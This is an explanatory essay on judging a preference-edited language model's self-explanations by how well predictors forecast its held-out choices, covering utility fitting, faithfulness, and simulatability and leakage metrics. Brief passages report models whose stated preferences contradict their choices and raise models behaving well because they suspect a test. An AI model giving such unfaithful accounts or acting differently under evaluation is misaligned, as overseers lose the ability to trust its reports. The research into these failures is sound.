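# Predicting a preference-edited language model's held-out choices from its own explanations

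## Edited preferences, stated reasons and why they are compared

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have preferences in at least a thin sense, in that a model's answers follow a pattern when someone offers it many choices of the same kind. Developers can change that pattern by training the model further or by intervening on its internal activity while it runs. They can then ask the changed model to explain its choices. One way to check the explanation is to see how well someone who reads it can predict the model's next choices.

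Suppose a developer has trained a model to prefer small, quiet flats. Given a choice between a one-room flat on a back street and a three-bedroom flat above a bar, the model picks the one-room flat. When the developer asks why, it answers that it cares most about quiet and counts extra floor space as a drawback. A reader who has seen only this answer must then guess which flat the model will choose from each of ten new pairs. The guess is easy when one flat is both smaller and quieter, but when the smaller flat is noisier, the reader has to work out from the answer whether size or quiet matters more.

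The training in this example is a *preference edit*, a deliberate change to what a model chooses. The ten new pairs are *held-out items* because the developer did not use them to make the edit or elicit the explanation. Some will be *changed items*, on which the model chooses differently after the edit. The reader is the *predictor*, a role that a second language model can also fill.

The example resembles a real experiment. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models on choices that followed randomly drawn preferences, so a model was as likely to learn to prefer small condos with low ceilings as large ones with high ceilings. But they asked the models for numbers rather than reasons in prose. Most of the closest experiments, which date from 2025 and 2026, test either edited preferences or free-text explanations, but not both.

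### Measuring preferences from choices

A single choice reveals little about a preference, so researchers ask a model to choose between many pairs of options and look for a pattern that accounts for its answers. Economists distinguish *revealed* preferences, which an observer infers from choices, from *stated* preferences, which people report when asked. This distinction is less clear for language models, because the model doesn't actually receive the option it picks. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) classes its method as mainly stated preference, because it asks the model which of two outcomes it would prefer, yet also calls the results revealed preferences. The prediction test relies on a different distinction, between what a model picks and the reasons it gives for picking it.

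Mazeika and colleagues described two outcomes to the model, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, labeled them A and B, and asked for a single letter. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, because models sometimes choose the same letter whichever outcome it labels. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders. It chose the money in either order when the amount was $10,000, and the car when the amount was $1,000. The researchers interpreted choosing the same letter in both orders as a sign of indifference, and averaging over the two orders records it as an even split.

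The answers give a probability for each pair, and from these the researchers fit a *utility function*, which assigns every outcome a number such that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher one. To allow for inconsistent answers, they treat each outcome's utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

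where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, of which the researchers needed to ask about 8,965. They then checked the fitted utilities on other pairs. For GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities matched the model's choice 92.0% of the time, against 50.3% for a program that answered at random.

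A utility function of this kind ranks outcomes but doesn't show which features of a kayak put it above a coffee mug. When the options share a set of attributes, researchers can also estimate *attribute weights*. Plunkett and colleagues described every option by five attributes, and the preferred option was the one with the higher weighted sum. Suppose the weights for a flat are −40 for size and +80 for quiet, with both attributes on a scale from 0 to 1. A small, noisy flat (size 0.2, quiet 0.3) scores −8 + 24 = 16. A large, quiet one (size 0.9, quiet 0.8) scores −36 + 64 = 28, so a model that likes small flats still chooses the large one. A reader who knows only that the model likes small, quiet flats would have to guess which of the two it would choose.

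Researchers recover such weights from a model's answers using logistic regression, which estimates how much a difference in each attribute shifts the odds of a choice. These *behavioural weights* can differ from the *target weights*, which the edit was meant to instil, because training rarely instils the targets exactly. Both can differ from the *reported weights*, which the model gives when asked.

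A fitted preference is a regularity in a model's choices. It does not show that the model wants anything, and it may have little influence on what the model does elsewhere. *do llms have desires*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test in which even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not make models' work better than when nothing was at stake, although harmful outcomes in the same prompts did change their behaviour.

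### Changing preferences by training

One way to edit a model's preferences is fine-tuning, which trains it further on selected examples. Another is steering, which alters its internal activations as it runs but leaves its parameters unchanged. Mazeika and colleagues used fine-tuning to try to give a small model the preferences of a citizen assembly, a body of randomly selected citizens that deliberates on public questions.

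No citizens took part. For each question the researchers drew six profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state, and assigned each profile to one of the two main parties at random. A larger model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then voted as each of the six people might. If four of them picked A, the target for that question was a two-thirds probability of A. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, on 10,196 such questions, with a loss for each question of

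−p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

where p is the assembly's vote share for A, and P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two letters. The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares. A second term penalised changes in the model's internal states on ordinary instruction-following text, to protect its other abilities.

On 2,550 questions outside the training set, the model agreed with the assembly's majority 73.2% of the time before the edit and 90.6% after it. In an earlier version of the paper, where ten simulated citizens discussed each question before voting, the figures were 41.7% and 79.6%. The figures measure agreement with a particular simulated electorate, and Mazeika and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

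The unedited model already agreed with the assembly on 73.2% of questions. Since each question has only two answers, the agreement rates before and after editing imply that the model changed its answer on between 17% and 36% of the test questions. On the rest, someone who knew only the unedited model's answers would have predicted the edited model's correctly.

### What new choices leave open

The score of 90.6% on new questions may mean that the model has taken on the assembly's preferences, but a model could also score well by learning a rank for each outcome's sentence, without learning what the simulated citizens cared about. Mazeika and colleagues built all their questions from 373 outcomes and divided them into training and test sets by question, not by outcome. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so a test question could be a new pairing of two sentences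 the model had already seen.

Mazeika and colleagues do offer some evidence of a broader change. On a set of US policy proposals, the edited model moved out of the tight cluster that most language models form. They take this as a sign of significant generalisation, though the policy questions used the same A-or-B format as the training. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and counted how often the model named the option with the highest value under its own fitted utilities. It did so 36.6% of the time before the edit and 30.0% after. They describe this as mostly preserved, which is fair, but most of the model's free-text answers departed from its fitted preferences both before and after the edit.

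The model trained to choose between flats raises the same doubt. It may have learned a general preference for small, quiet places, which would carry over to hotel rooms and offices, or it may have learned only a set of answers about flats. Its choices between more pairs of flats cannot show which it learned. Asking the model might help, if its answer can be trusted.

The model might reply that it wanted somewhere small and quiet, which describes its new preference. It might instead praise the flat's generous proportions, because it is still describing the human taste for space it picked up before the edit. Or it might mention the good schools nearby, which never influenced its choices. A model's stated preferences can differ from its choices even without an edit. Mazeika and colleagues report that models deny ranking one group's lives above another's when asked directly, but GPT-4o's pairwise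 choices implied a willingness to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

An edit makes such mismatches easier to detect. The researchers know what they tried to change, and if they choose an unusual preference, neither the model nor the predictor can guess it from common sense. A predictor who believes the remark about generous proportions will mispredict just those flats where the edit changed the model's choice.

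### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

The terms for these failures come from earlier work on explaining AI systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate *plausibility*, how convincing people find an explanation, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. They argue that researchers should evaluate faithfulness independently of plausibility and measure it by degree instead of just declaring a method unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a related warning from Oana-Maria Camburu that a good argument for the correct answer is not the same as an accurate description of how the model reached its answer.

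Editing a model's preferences can make a faithful explanation sound unreasonable. Most people would choose the larger of two flats at the same price, so an explanation that cites the extra space as a benefit sounds sensible, and one that cites it as a drawback sounds odd. If a model has been edited to prefer smaller flats, the odd explanation is the faithful one. Anyone who graded explanations by how reasonable they sound would mark the model down for an accurate answer.

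In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg treat plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. People explain to teach, assign blame or persuade, and an explanation can persuade whether or not it is faithful. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers may create the same kind of incentive.

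Faithfulness is also much harder to measure than plausibility. Researchers can ask people whether an explanation convinces them, but they can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, such as success at predicting the model's choices. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so conclusions vary across tasks and models.

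### Explanations before and after the choice

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token can depend on all the text before it. If the model chooses first and explains afterwards, its explanation can therefore be based on the choice itself. After choosing a small, quiet flat, for example, the model can infer that it likes small, quiet flats, as any observer could. The inference may well be correct and may help a predictor, but it need not depend on whatever produced the choice.

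Reasons written before a choice, as in the "chain of thought" that many models write before they answer, can help produce that choice. They are therefore more likely to be faithful than reasons given afterward, though a chain of thought can still leave out factors that swayed the answer. Asking for reasons first also changes the process being studied. The forced-choice questions of Mazeika and colleagues allow only a single letter, with no written reasoning. The same model might choose differently after writing a paragraph about the two options, so a predictor who uses that paragraph to predict one-letter answers is relying on a description of a somewhat different process.

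Plunkett and colleagues avoided both difficulties. They showed the model a pair of options and told it to report how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without stating a decision. They collected choices and reports in separate conversations, so the model could not refer to its earlier choices when reporting. For each kind of decision, they averaged its reports over ten such prompts. They contrast this with research on chains of thought, which typically tests whether a model mentions the major influences on its answer unprompted. A model may be able to report an influence when asked and still leave it out of its chain of thought.

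### Simulatability

The idea of judging an explanation by the predictions it supports predates today's chatbots. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed giving people an explanation and an input and asking them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output was correct. Researchers now call the property these tests measure *simulatability*. Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed "counterfactual simulation", in which people say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In later work, including Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor instead forecasts what the model will do with an altered input. *Counterfactual simulatability* now means how well an explanation of one decision lets someone predict the model's decisions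 on other, related inputs.

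## How the test is run and scored

To run the test, researchers edit a model's preferences, check that the edit worked, ask the model to explain how it chooses, and have predictors use the explanation to forecast its choices on held-out items. They have tried every step, but mostly in separate experiments. Plunkett and colleagues' study and a follow-up used no predictors, while studies of counterfactual simulatability did not edit the models' preferences.

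### From the edit to the prediction

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters and gave each one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. For each character, they drew five target weights at random between −100 and +100 and used them to determine 50 choices. They trained the models on the resulting 5,000 choices. The training data never included the weights, so a model could not memorise and repeat them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) applied the same method to Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download.

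The researcher next checks that the edit worked. Plunkett and colleagues had each trained model make 50 new choices for every character. The weights behind these choices correlated with the target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Without this check, a researcher could blame the explanation for a failure of the edit. If a trained model still preferred large flats, an explanation that reported this preference would be accurate, however badly it matched the target. Running the unedited model on the same items also identifies the changed items.

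Researchers then ask for explanations in a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier choices. Plunkett and colleagues asked the models to rate each attribute from −100 to 100, both before and after training. GPT-4o's ratings before training correlated at only 0.10 with the weights it had after training, so common sense could not have produced the trained model's more accurate reports. A free-text version of the test would ask for reasons in prose instead.

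Most free-text studies don't separate choices from explanations this way. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had each model answer a question and explain its answer in a single response, then tested the explanation on similar questions. They varied whether the answer or the explanation came first.

The predictor then forecasts the model's choice on each held-out item, once without the explanation and once with it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this comparison with people as well as language models. They described the model to participants as a robot and told them to predict the robot's answer rather than give the answer they believed. This instruction matters even more for an edited model, because a predictor that relies on its own taste is likely to get the changed items wrong.

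The predictor must not be able to query the edited model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had predictors judge whether a given change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Some predictors had tools for inspecting the model's internal activity, but none could change the prompt or the activity, since that would have let them observe the result instead of predicting it. In practice, anyone with access to the model could run it on the new items, so the prediction is useful only as a measure of the explanation.

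Researchers also have to choose a baseline, meaning what the predictor sees when the explanation is missing. In their main experiment, Mayne and colleagues showed it an earlier question, the model's answer to that question and the new question. In a second version it saw only the new question, so the measured improvement included whatever it could learn from the earlier answer. The smallest model they tested, Qwen3-0.6B, had one of the lowest scores under the first baseline and the highest under the second. Mayne and colleagues point out that it almost always gave the same answer across a whole dataset, so the predictor could learn a lot from a single example. Seeing an edited model choose one small, quiet flat similarly helps a predictor guess its later choices, even without an explanation.

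### Precision and generality

The simplest score is the share of predictions that turn out right. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, restrict it to items on which the explanation implies an answer. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader can infer what it will answer about penguins but not what it will answer about submarines. Their measure, *simulation precision*, is

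precision = (1 / |C\*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

where C\* is the set of new inputs for which the predictor can infer an answer, |C\*| is their number, h(x′) is the inferred answer to input x′ and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over every input in C\*.

Suppose an explanation implies an answer for six of ten pairs of flats, and five of those answers are correct. Its precision, which excludes the other four pairs, is 5/6, or 83%. If the predictor had to guess on those four and got two right, its accuracy over all ten would be 70%.

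An explanation scores high on precision if the answers it implies are correct, even if it covers only easy cases or the predictor would have guessed those answers anyway. Deciding what an explanation implies also takes judgement. Chen and colleagues had three people assess each item and told them to use ordinary knowledge only for what the explanation didn't cover. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 agreed with them almost as well, at 0.49, while the older GPT-3 scored 0.34.

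To capture breadth, Chen and colleagues added *simulation generality*:

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″)

where α measures how similar two inputs are and the average runs over all pairs in C\*. They measured similarity by shared words and by comparing numerical representations of the sentences. A claim about all birds bears on a more varied set of questions than a claim about eagles, so it scores higher. It scores higher even if it is false. The measure also suits questions in ordinary prose better than lists of attributes. Two pairs of flats described in the same format share most of their words, even if one tests the trade-off between size and quiet and the other tests neither. For such items a researcher would do better to compare the attributes themselves.

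Unanswered questions can also distort comparisons. One of Hong and Roth's sets of yes-or-no questions came with extra background facts. Without an explanation, their weaker model predictor scored 40.5% on it, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The predictor could decline to infer an answer, and these refusals were probably counted as errors. If so, some of the improvement from an explanation may come from the predictor answering more often. Hong and Roth therefore also report how often it answered and how accurate those answers were.

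### Gain over a baseline

Mayne and colleagues subtract what the predictor could do without help. If Acc_with and Acc_without are its accuracy with and without the explanation, then

simulatability gain = Acc_with − Acc_without

An improvement from 60% to 75% is a gain of 15 points. So is an improvement from 80% to 95%, although it removes three quarters of the predictor's errors and the other removes only three eighths. To account for this, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest improvement possible:

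normalised gain = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

The two improvements now score 0.375 and 0.75. A score of 1 means that the explanation removed every error, 0 means that it made no difference, and a negative score means that it misled the predictor. Scores can fall below −1. With a baseline accuracy of 60%, an explanation that made every prediction wrong would score −1.5. The score is also unstable when the baseline is high. At 95%, one more correct answer per hundred raises it by 0.20.

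Both versions reward information that the predictor lacked, but they don't show what kind of information it was. This is a particular problem after a preference edit. On changed items, a predictor relying on common sense might be right only 20% of the time. If it were told only that the model has unusual preferences, it could reverse all its guesses and score 80%, a normalised gain of 0.75, without learning whether the model's choices depend on size, noise or light.

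Accuracy of any kind also depends on how likely a claim must seem before the predictor says yes. Karvonen and colleagues asked predictors for a probability and reported a second measure, the *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC), which is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every true claim above every false one scores 1. In a related experiment, they trained a large Qwen model to predict its own behaviour. On one balanced set of claims, it affirmed 45% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, an accuracy of 72%. They note that the model was too reluctant to say yes, so its accuracy understated how well it could tell true claims from false ones.

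When the model answers in free text rather than choosing between two options, a prediction can be partly right. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* therefore measures gain by exact matches and by F1, a standard score for partial matches. Rewriting a short statement of the most influential evidence as fluent prose produced only very small gains on these measures.

### Adjusting for leakage

An explanation can also raise accuracy by giving away the answer, which is called leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had predictors guess the same individual answers that the explanations were about, so leakage was common. For a question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, the model chose "exhaustion" and explained that such runners are likely to be exhausted. This reveals the answer but almost nothing about how the model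 reached it.

Hase and colleagues trained a small language model as the predictor and tested it on each item three times: with only the question, with only the explanation, and with both. If it was right with only the explanation, they classed the explanation as leaking. They then calculated the average gain separately for the two groups:

LAS₀ = average of (1[right with both] − 1[right with question only]) over non-leaking items

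LAS₁ = the same average over leaking items

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the predictor's accuracy by 20 points, while the other ten lower it by 10 points. The ordinary gain is 17 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is only 5. For one system that Hase and colleagues tested, the predictor guessed 93.7% of answers correctly from the explanations, yet the leakage-adjusted score was −15.8 because the non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the predictor.

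The adjustment rewards explanations that help without giving the answer away, but it becomes fragile when nearly all explanations give it away. By the predictor's estimate, about 97% of the human-written explanations in one dataset leaked the answer, so the remaining 3% determined half the score. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) similarly objects that frequent leakage can overwhelm the averaging.

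Because each choice has only two options, a predictor who sees the explanation but not the flats will still guess the right letter half the time. About half of the explanations that reveal nothing about the choice would therefore count as leaking. Measuring the predictor's confidence, instead of whether the guess is right, would reduce the problem. Hase and colleagues tried this with as many as 100 levels of leakage, and the scores on their data typically changed by less than a point.

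As Chen and colleagues argue, held-out items remove the most obvious leaks, because the explanation of one choice doesn't contain the answer to another. But if a new pair closely resembles the one the model explained, an explanation that only repeats its preference for the flat on the back street will still reveal the answer.

### Target, behavioural and reported weights

When the explanation consists of numbers, researchers can score it without a predictor, by comparing the lists of target, behavioural and reported weights.

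To estimate the behavioural weights by logistic regression, researchers first take the difference between options A and B on each attribute i and divide it by the attribute's range:

dᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

If floor space runs from 20 to 120 square metres, a flat of 50 square metres against one of 90 gives a difference of −0.4. The regression then looks for the weights w that best fit

P(model chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅))

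Plunkett and colleagues fitted this formula to the letters the models chose. Atkinson and colleagues used the probability the model gave each letter, because a 98% preference for A carries more information than a 52% one. This let them estimate five weights from only 16 choices per character.

The regression can separate two attributes only if they vary independently. If every small flat in the test were also quiet, we could not tell from the choices which of the two attributes mattered. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) describe a severe form of this problem in work on human preferences. They represent each option, such as a film or a response to a moral dilemma, by 4,096 numbers, far too many to estimate weights for from a few dozen choices. They therefore have a language model identify a small set of relevant dimensions, ten in the case of films, and estimate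 weights only for those. Atkinson and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing each attribute at random from its range.

The overall size of the fitted weights doesn't measure importance. Doubling all five weights would leave the preferred option in every pair unchanged and only make the model's choices look more consistent. Atkinson and colleagues therefore rescale the weights so that the largest has an absolute value of 100, and both studies compare the lists by correlation, which ignores scale.

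Each of the three possible correlations tests something different:

- Target with behavioural: whether the edit changed the model's choices as intended. Atkinson and colleagues call this decision performance.
- Behavioural with reported: whether the model's description matches its choices, whatever the edit was meant to do. For explanations in numbers, this is the measure of faithfulness.
- Target with reported: whether the description matches the intended preference. A high value could come from a model that describes the intended preference and acts on another.

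Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. Partway through training, one of Atkinson and colleagues' models had a decision performance of 0.82 but a faithfulness of only about 0.25. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's behavioural weights correlated at 0.84 with the targets and at 0.54 with its reports. Given those two figures, the correlation between targets and reports could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.91.

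Correlation also misses errors that shift every weight by the same amount. Suppose a model's choices reveal weights of −60 for size, 20 for quiet and 40 for light, but its reported weights are −10, 70 and 90. Each reported weight is 50 too high, so the correlation is 1. But a reader who relied on the report would think size hardly mattered and would mispredict many choices.

### From weights to choices

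The angle between the two lists of weights, a different measure of their similarity, gives a prediction score directly. The illustrative calculation below uses invented weights and does not come from any of these papers. It assumes that the model always chooses the option with the higher weighted sum, that the predictor applies the reported weights without error, and that the attribute differences between options are spread equally in all directions.

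Each list of weights can be represented as an arrow in a space with one axis per attribute. A pair of flats is a point in that space, given by its attribute differences. The boundary between the model's choices is the flat surface through the origin at right angles to its behavioural arrow. The model chooses A if the point lies on the same side of this boundary as the arrow, and B if it lies on the opposite side. The predictor uses a similar boundary at right angles to the reported arrow.

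If the arrows are at an angle θ, so are the boundaries. Seen along the line where they cross, the boundaries form an X. The model and the predictor disagree about points in two opposite wedges of the X, each of angle θ. Since the points are spread equally in all directions, the share that falls inside the wedges is 2θ out of a full circle of 2π, or θ/π. Therefore

share of items on which they agree = 1 − θ/π

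with θ in radians, or 1 − θ/180 in degrees.

Take behavioural weights of (80, −40, 20) for size, noise and light, and reported weights of (60, −10, −30). The report has the direction of the first two attributes right, but understates noise and treats light as a drawback. The cosine of the angle is the sum of the products divided by the lengths of the two arrows:

cos θ = (80×60 + 40×10 − 20×30) / (√8400 × √4600) = 4600 / 6216 ≈ 0.74

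The angle is about 42 degrees, so a predictor using the report would be right on about 76% of items.

One such item has differences between A and B of (0.1, 0.5, 0.2), so A is slightly larger, much noisier and a little lighter. The behavioural weights give 8 − 20 + 4 = −8 and the reported weights give 6 − 5 − 6 = −5. Both are negative, so the model chooses B, as predicted. On another item, with differences of (0.2, 0.1, 0.5), A is much lighter. The behavioural weights give 16 − 4 + 10 = 22, so the model chooses A. The reported weights give 12 − 1 − 15 = −4, so the prediction is B, which is wrong.

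If the predictor would have been right 60% of the time without the report, the normalised gain is (0.765 − 0.60) / 0.40, or about 0.41. The table gives the results for other angles with the same baseline.

| Cosine between behavioural and reported weights | Angle | Correct predictions | Normalised gain from a 60% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 50% | −0.25 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 67% | 0.17 |
| 0.74 | 42° | 76% | 0.41 |
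| 0.90 | 26° | 86% | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 90% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0° | 100% | 1 |

Accuracy rises slowly with cosine at first, then quickly as the cosine approaches 1. Even with a report whose cosine is 0.90, one prediction in seven is wrong. When weights are drawn evenly around zero, as in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, cosine and correlation should be similar. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.54 would then correspond to roughly 68% correct predictions, though nobody tested this by giving those reports to a predictor.

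The formula is only approximate for real items whose attributes are drawn at random from fixed ranges, because these items fill a box rather than a sphere. If researchers select pairs in which the choice depends on one attribute, the formula's result can be much too high or much too low. A predictor working from prose also has to guess the weights, because "I care most about quiet" fits many sets of weights.

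### Inconsistent choices

If a model's choice varies when the same item is repeated, no explanation can make the model fully predictable. A predictor does best by naming the more common choice. If the model picks A with probability q on an item, this strategy is right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. The average of that larger probability over all items is the highest accuracy any predictor can expect.

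Mayne and colleagues estimated this ceiling by asking two models the same questions many times. Perfect knowledge of each model's usual answers would have given a normalised gain of 0.778 for Qwen3-32B and 0.910 for Gemma-3-27B. The measured gains were 0.356 and 0.349, so inconsistent answers explained less than half of the shortfall. They add that a fully faithful explanation would mention the model's uncertainty, but they never saw one that did.

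A little inconsistency in a model's choices can noticeably change its score. Suppose the model in the worked example goes against its weights on one item in ten, at random. The predictor's accuracy then falls from 76.5% to 71.2%, and the baseline from 60% to 58%. The normalised gain drops from 0.41 to 0.31, even though the explanation describes the weights just as well.

Plunkett and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer each time. This makes the choices repeatable, but a near-tie then looks the same as a firm preference. Karvonen and colleagues instead sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt and measured how often the behaviour occurred. They counted a shift of at least 50 percentage points as a change and a shift of 15 or less as no change, and they discarded everything in between. This makes their labels reliable, but their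 scores cover only clear cases.

The order of the options causes a more regular kind of inconsistency. GPT-4o chose option A whether it was $3,000 or a car, which no explanation about money or cars could predict. If a model picks the same letter in both orders on 20% of pairs, a predictor that goes by the contents will be right in one order and wrong in the other on those pairs, which limits its accuracy to 90%. Researchers can present every held-out pair in both orders and count a pair as a tie if the model's choice changes with the order. Order can also distort the behavioural weights. Atkinson and colleagues' regression has no term for a general lean towards A, so if small flats appeared mostly as option A, such a lean would look like a preference for small flats.

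### How many items and predictors

When the test has few items, chance can greatly affect the score. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 76.5%, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points with 50 items and just under 4 with 500.

The margin of error for the gain also depends on how often the explanation changes a prediction. If the explanation corrects 25% of all predictions and makes another 8.5% wrong, the gain is 16.5 points. With 50 items, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 32 points, so the explanation could be nearly useless or very informative. With 500 items, it runs from about 12 to 21 points. A test that reports changed items separately needs enough of them to give a clear result.

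These figures rest on the assumption that every item is independent. But testing one explanation with 500 items doesn't show how well edited models explain themselves in general, which is a reason to make many different edits, as Plunkett and colleagues did with their 100 characters. For related items, researchers can use a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole groups of results at random and records how much the score varies. Mayne and colleagues used one on 7,000 pairs of questions and got an interval of 0.335 to 0.377 for Qwen3-32B's normalised gain.

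The result also depends on the predictor. Mayne and colleagues used five language models as predictors. With the explanations, the least accurate improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, and the most accurate from 79.4% to 84.2%. Their normalised gains, which divide by the room for improvement, were closer but still different, at 0.34 and 0.23. Ranking the explained models by how useful their explanations were gave similar results across predictors, with a rank agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hong and Roth likewise found that explanations helped their weaker predictor about twice as much as their stronger one.

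Predictors also have biases. Hong and Roth measured how often their predictors repeated the model's answer to the original question. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite error. When the model's answer stayed the same, their predictors wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation, and 12% to 20% with it. One predictor, a Gemma model, also seemed to improve more with explanations from other Gemma models. Using predictors from several developers makes the average less dependent on any one of these biases.

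People and language models can also use the same explanation differently. In Hase and colleagues' study, three of the researchers acted as predictors on 600 items. They agreed fairly well with the model predictor on which explanations leaked (rank correlation 0.53), but much less on how much each explanation helped (0.29). The people were better at predicting human answers and the model was better at predicting a model's, by an average of about 13 percentage points. A high score with model predictors may therefore overstate how well a person could use the same explanation.

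## The view that prediction is the right test of an explanation

A developer who has trained a model to prefer small, quiet flats can look up how it chose on the training examples, but wants to know how it will choose among flats that haven't been listed yet. On one view, an explanation is worth having if it helps answer that question, and the way to test it is to have someone use it to make predictions.

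Mayne and colleagues turn this view into the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer better predict what the model does with related inputs. In a plain-language summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues give the example of a model that helps to hire staff. If the model's explanation is that gender had no weight in its decision, an observer will expect the same decision about an identical applicant of another gender. If the decision changes, the observer can tell that the explanation was wrong without looking inside the model.

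### The case for the test

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so any check on an explanation has to rely on behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses normalised gain to measure faithfulness, on the grounds that people mostly use explanations to learn which features a model relies on, and that simulatability tests this.

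Chen and colleagues note that a model's parameters are a perfectly faithful account of it, since they determine every output, but nobody could predict an answer by reading them. The researchers want explanations to give people a correct *mental model* of the system, meaning a working idea of what it will do in different situations. People with a good mental model know when to rely on the system.

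Researchers already judge some other explanations by how well they predict. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for explaining machine-learning models, fit a simple formula to a complicated model's behaviour around a particular input, and the formula is good if it predicts what the model does there. Mayne and colleagues likewise treat a written explanation as a simple stand-in for the model that wrote it.

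They also argue that the main alternative test has stopped working. In it, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. If the model follows the hint, they check whether its explanation mentions it. The newest models increasingly ignore such hints, which leaves nothing to disclose, and Anthropic dropped the test when it evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither a prediction test nor a preference edit requires the model to follow a planted hint, and researchers can confirm the edit's effect beforehand.

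The test also does not require that the explanation helped produce the choice. Mayne and colleagues expect models to do more and more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their explanations will often play no part in reaching the answer. Such an explanation can still be accurate, and they think researchers should measure its accuracy.

A developer could run the model on new items, but someone first has to think of them. Testing ten more pairs of flats reveals ten more choices, while an explanation that mentions small, quiet places of any kind might prompt the developer to check how the model now books hotel rooms. Karvonen and colleagues add that people need explanations most when no experiment can settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. They defend prediction as a proxy for these cases because there is little reason to trust a method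 on them if it fails on questions with checkable answers.

Supporters of the test differ on how much it shows. Mayne and colleagues use it to measure faithfulness. Hong and Roth claim only that explanations can help users, and they say an explanation may improve predictions without describing the model's internal process. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) likewise describes simulatability as a shift from internal faithfulness to usefulness. A claim of usefulness is much easier to defend than a claim of faithfulness, and it may be enough for a developer who only wants to predict an edited model's choices.

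### The first test of free-text explanations

Chen and colleagues were the first to test free-text explanations by having predictors forecast a model's answers to other questions. They studied OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning. Stanford Human Preference presents a post with two responses and asks which response is preferable. Unlike most tasks in the field, this one involves a preference, but it is about other people's writing, and the researchers did nothing to change it.

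For each explanation, language models wrote new questions that it seemed relevant to, ten for StrategyQA and six for the preference task. The people who judged what each StrategyQA explanation implied had to pass an entry exam by answering at least nine of eleven questions correctly. GPT-4 alone made the predictions for the preference task, where it had agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. That agreement was only 0.27, about half the figure for StrategyQA, so the task was hard even for careful readers.

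Testing explanations by prediction can catch one that is sensible and factually sound but gives a false idea of what the model will answer next. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when the researchers asked GPT-4 about pork belly, it said it wasn't hard to find.

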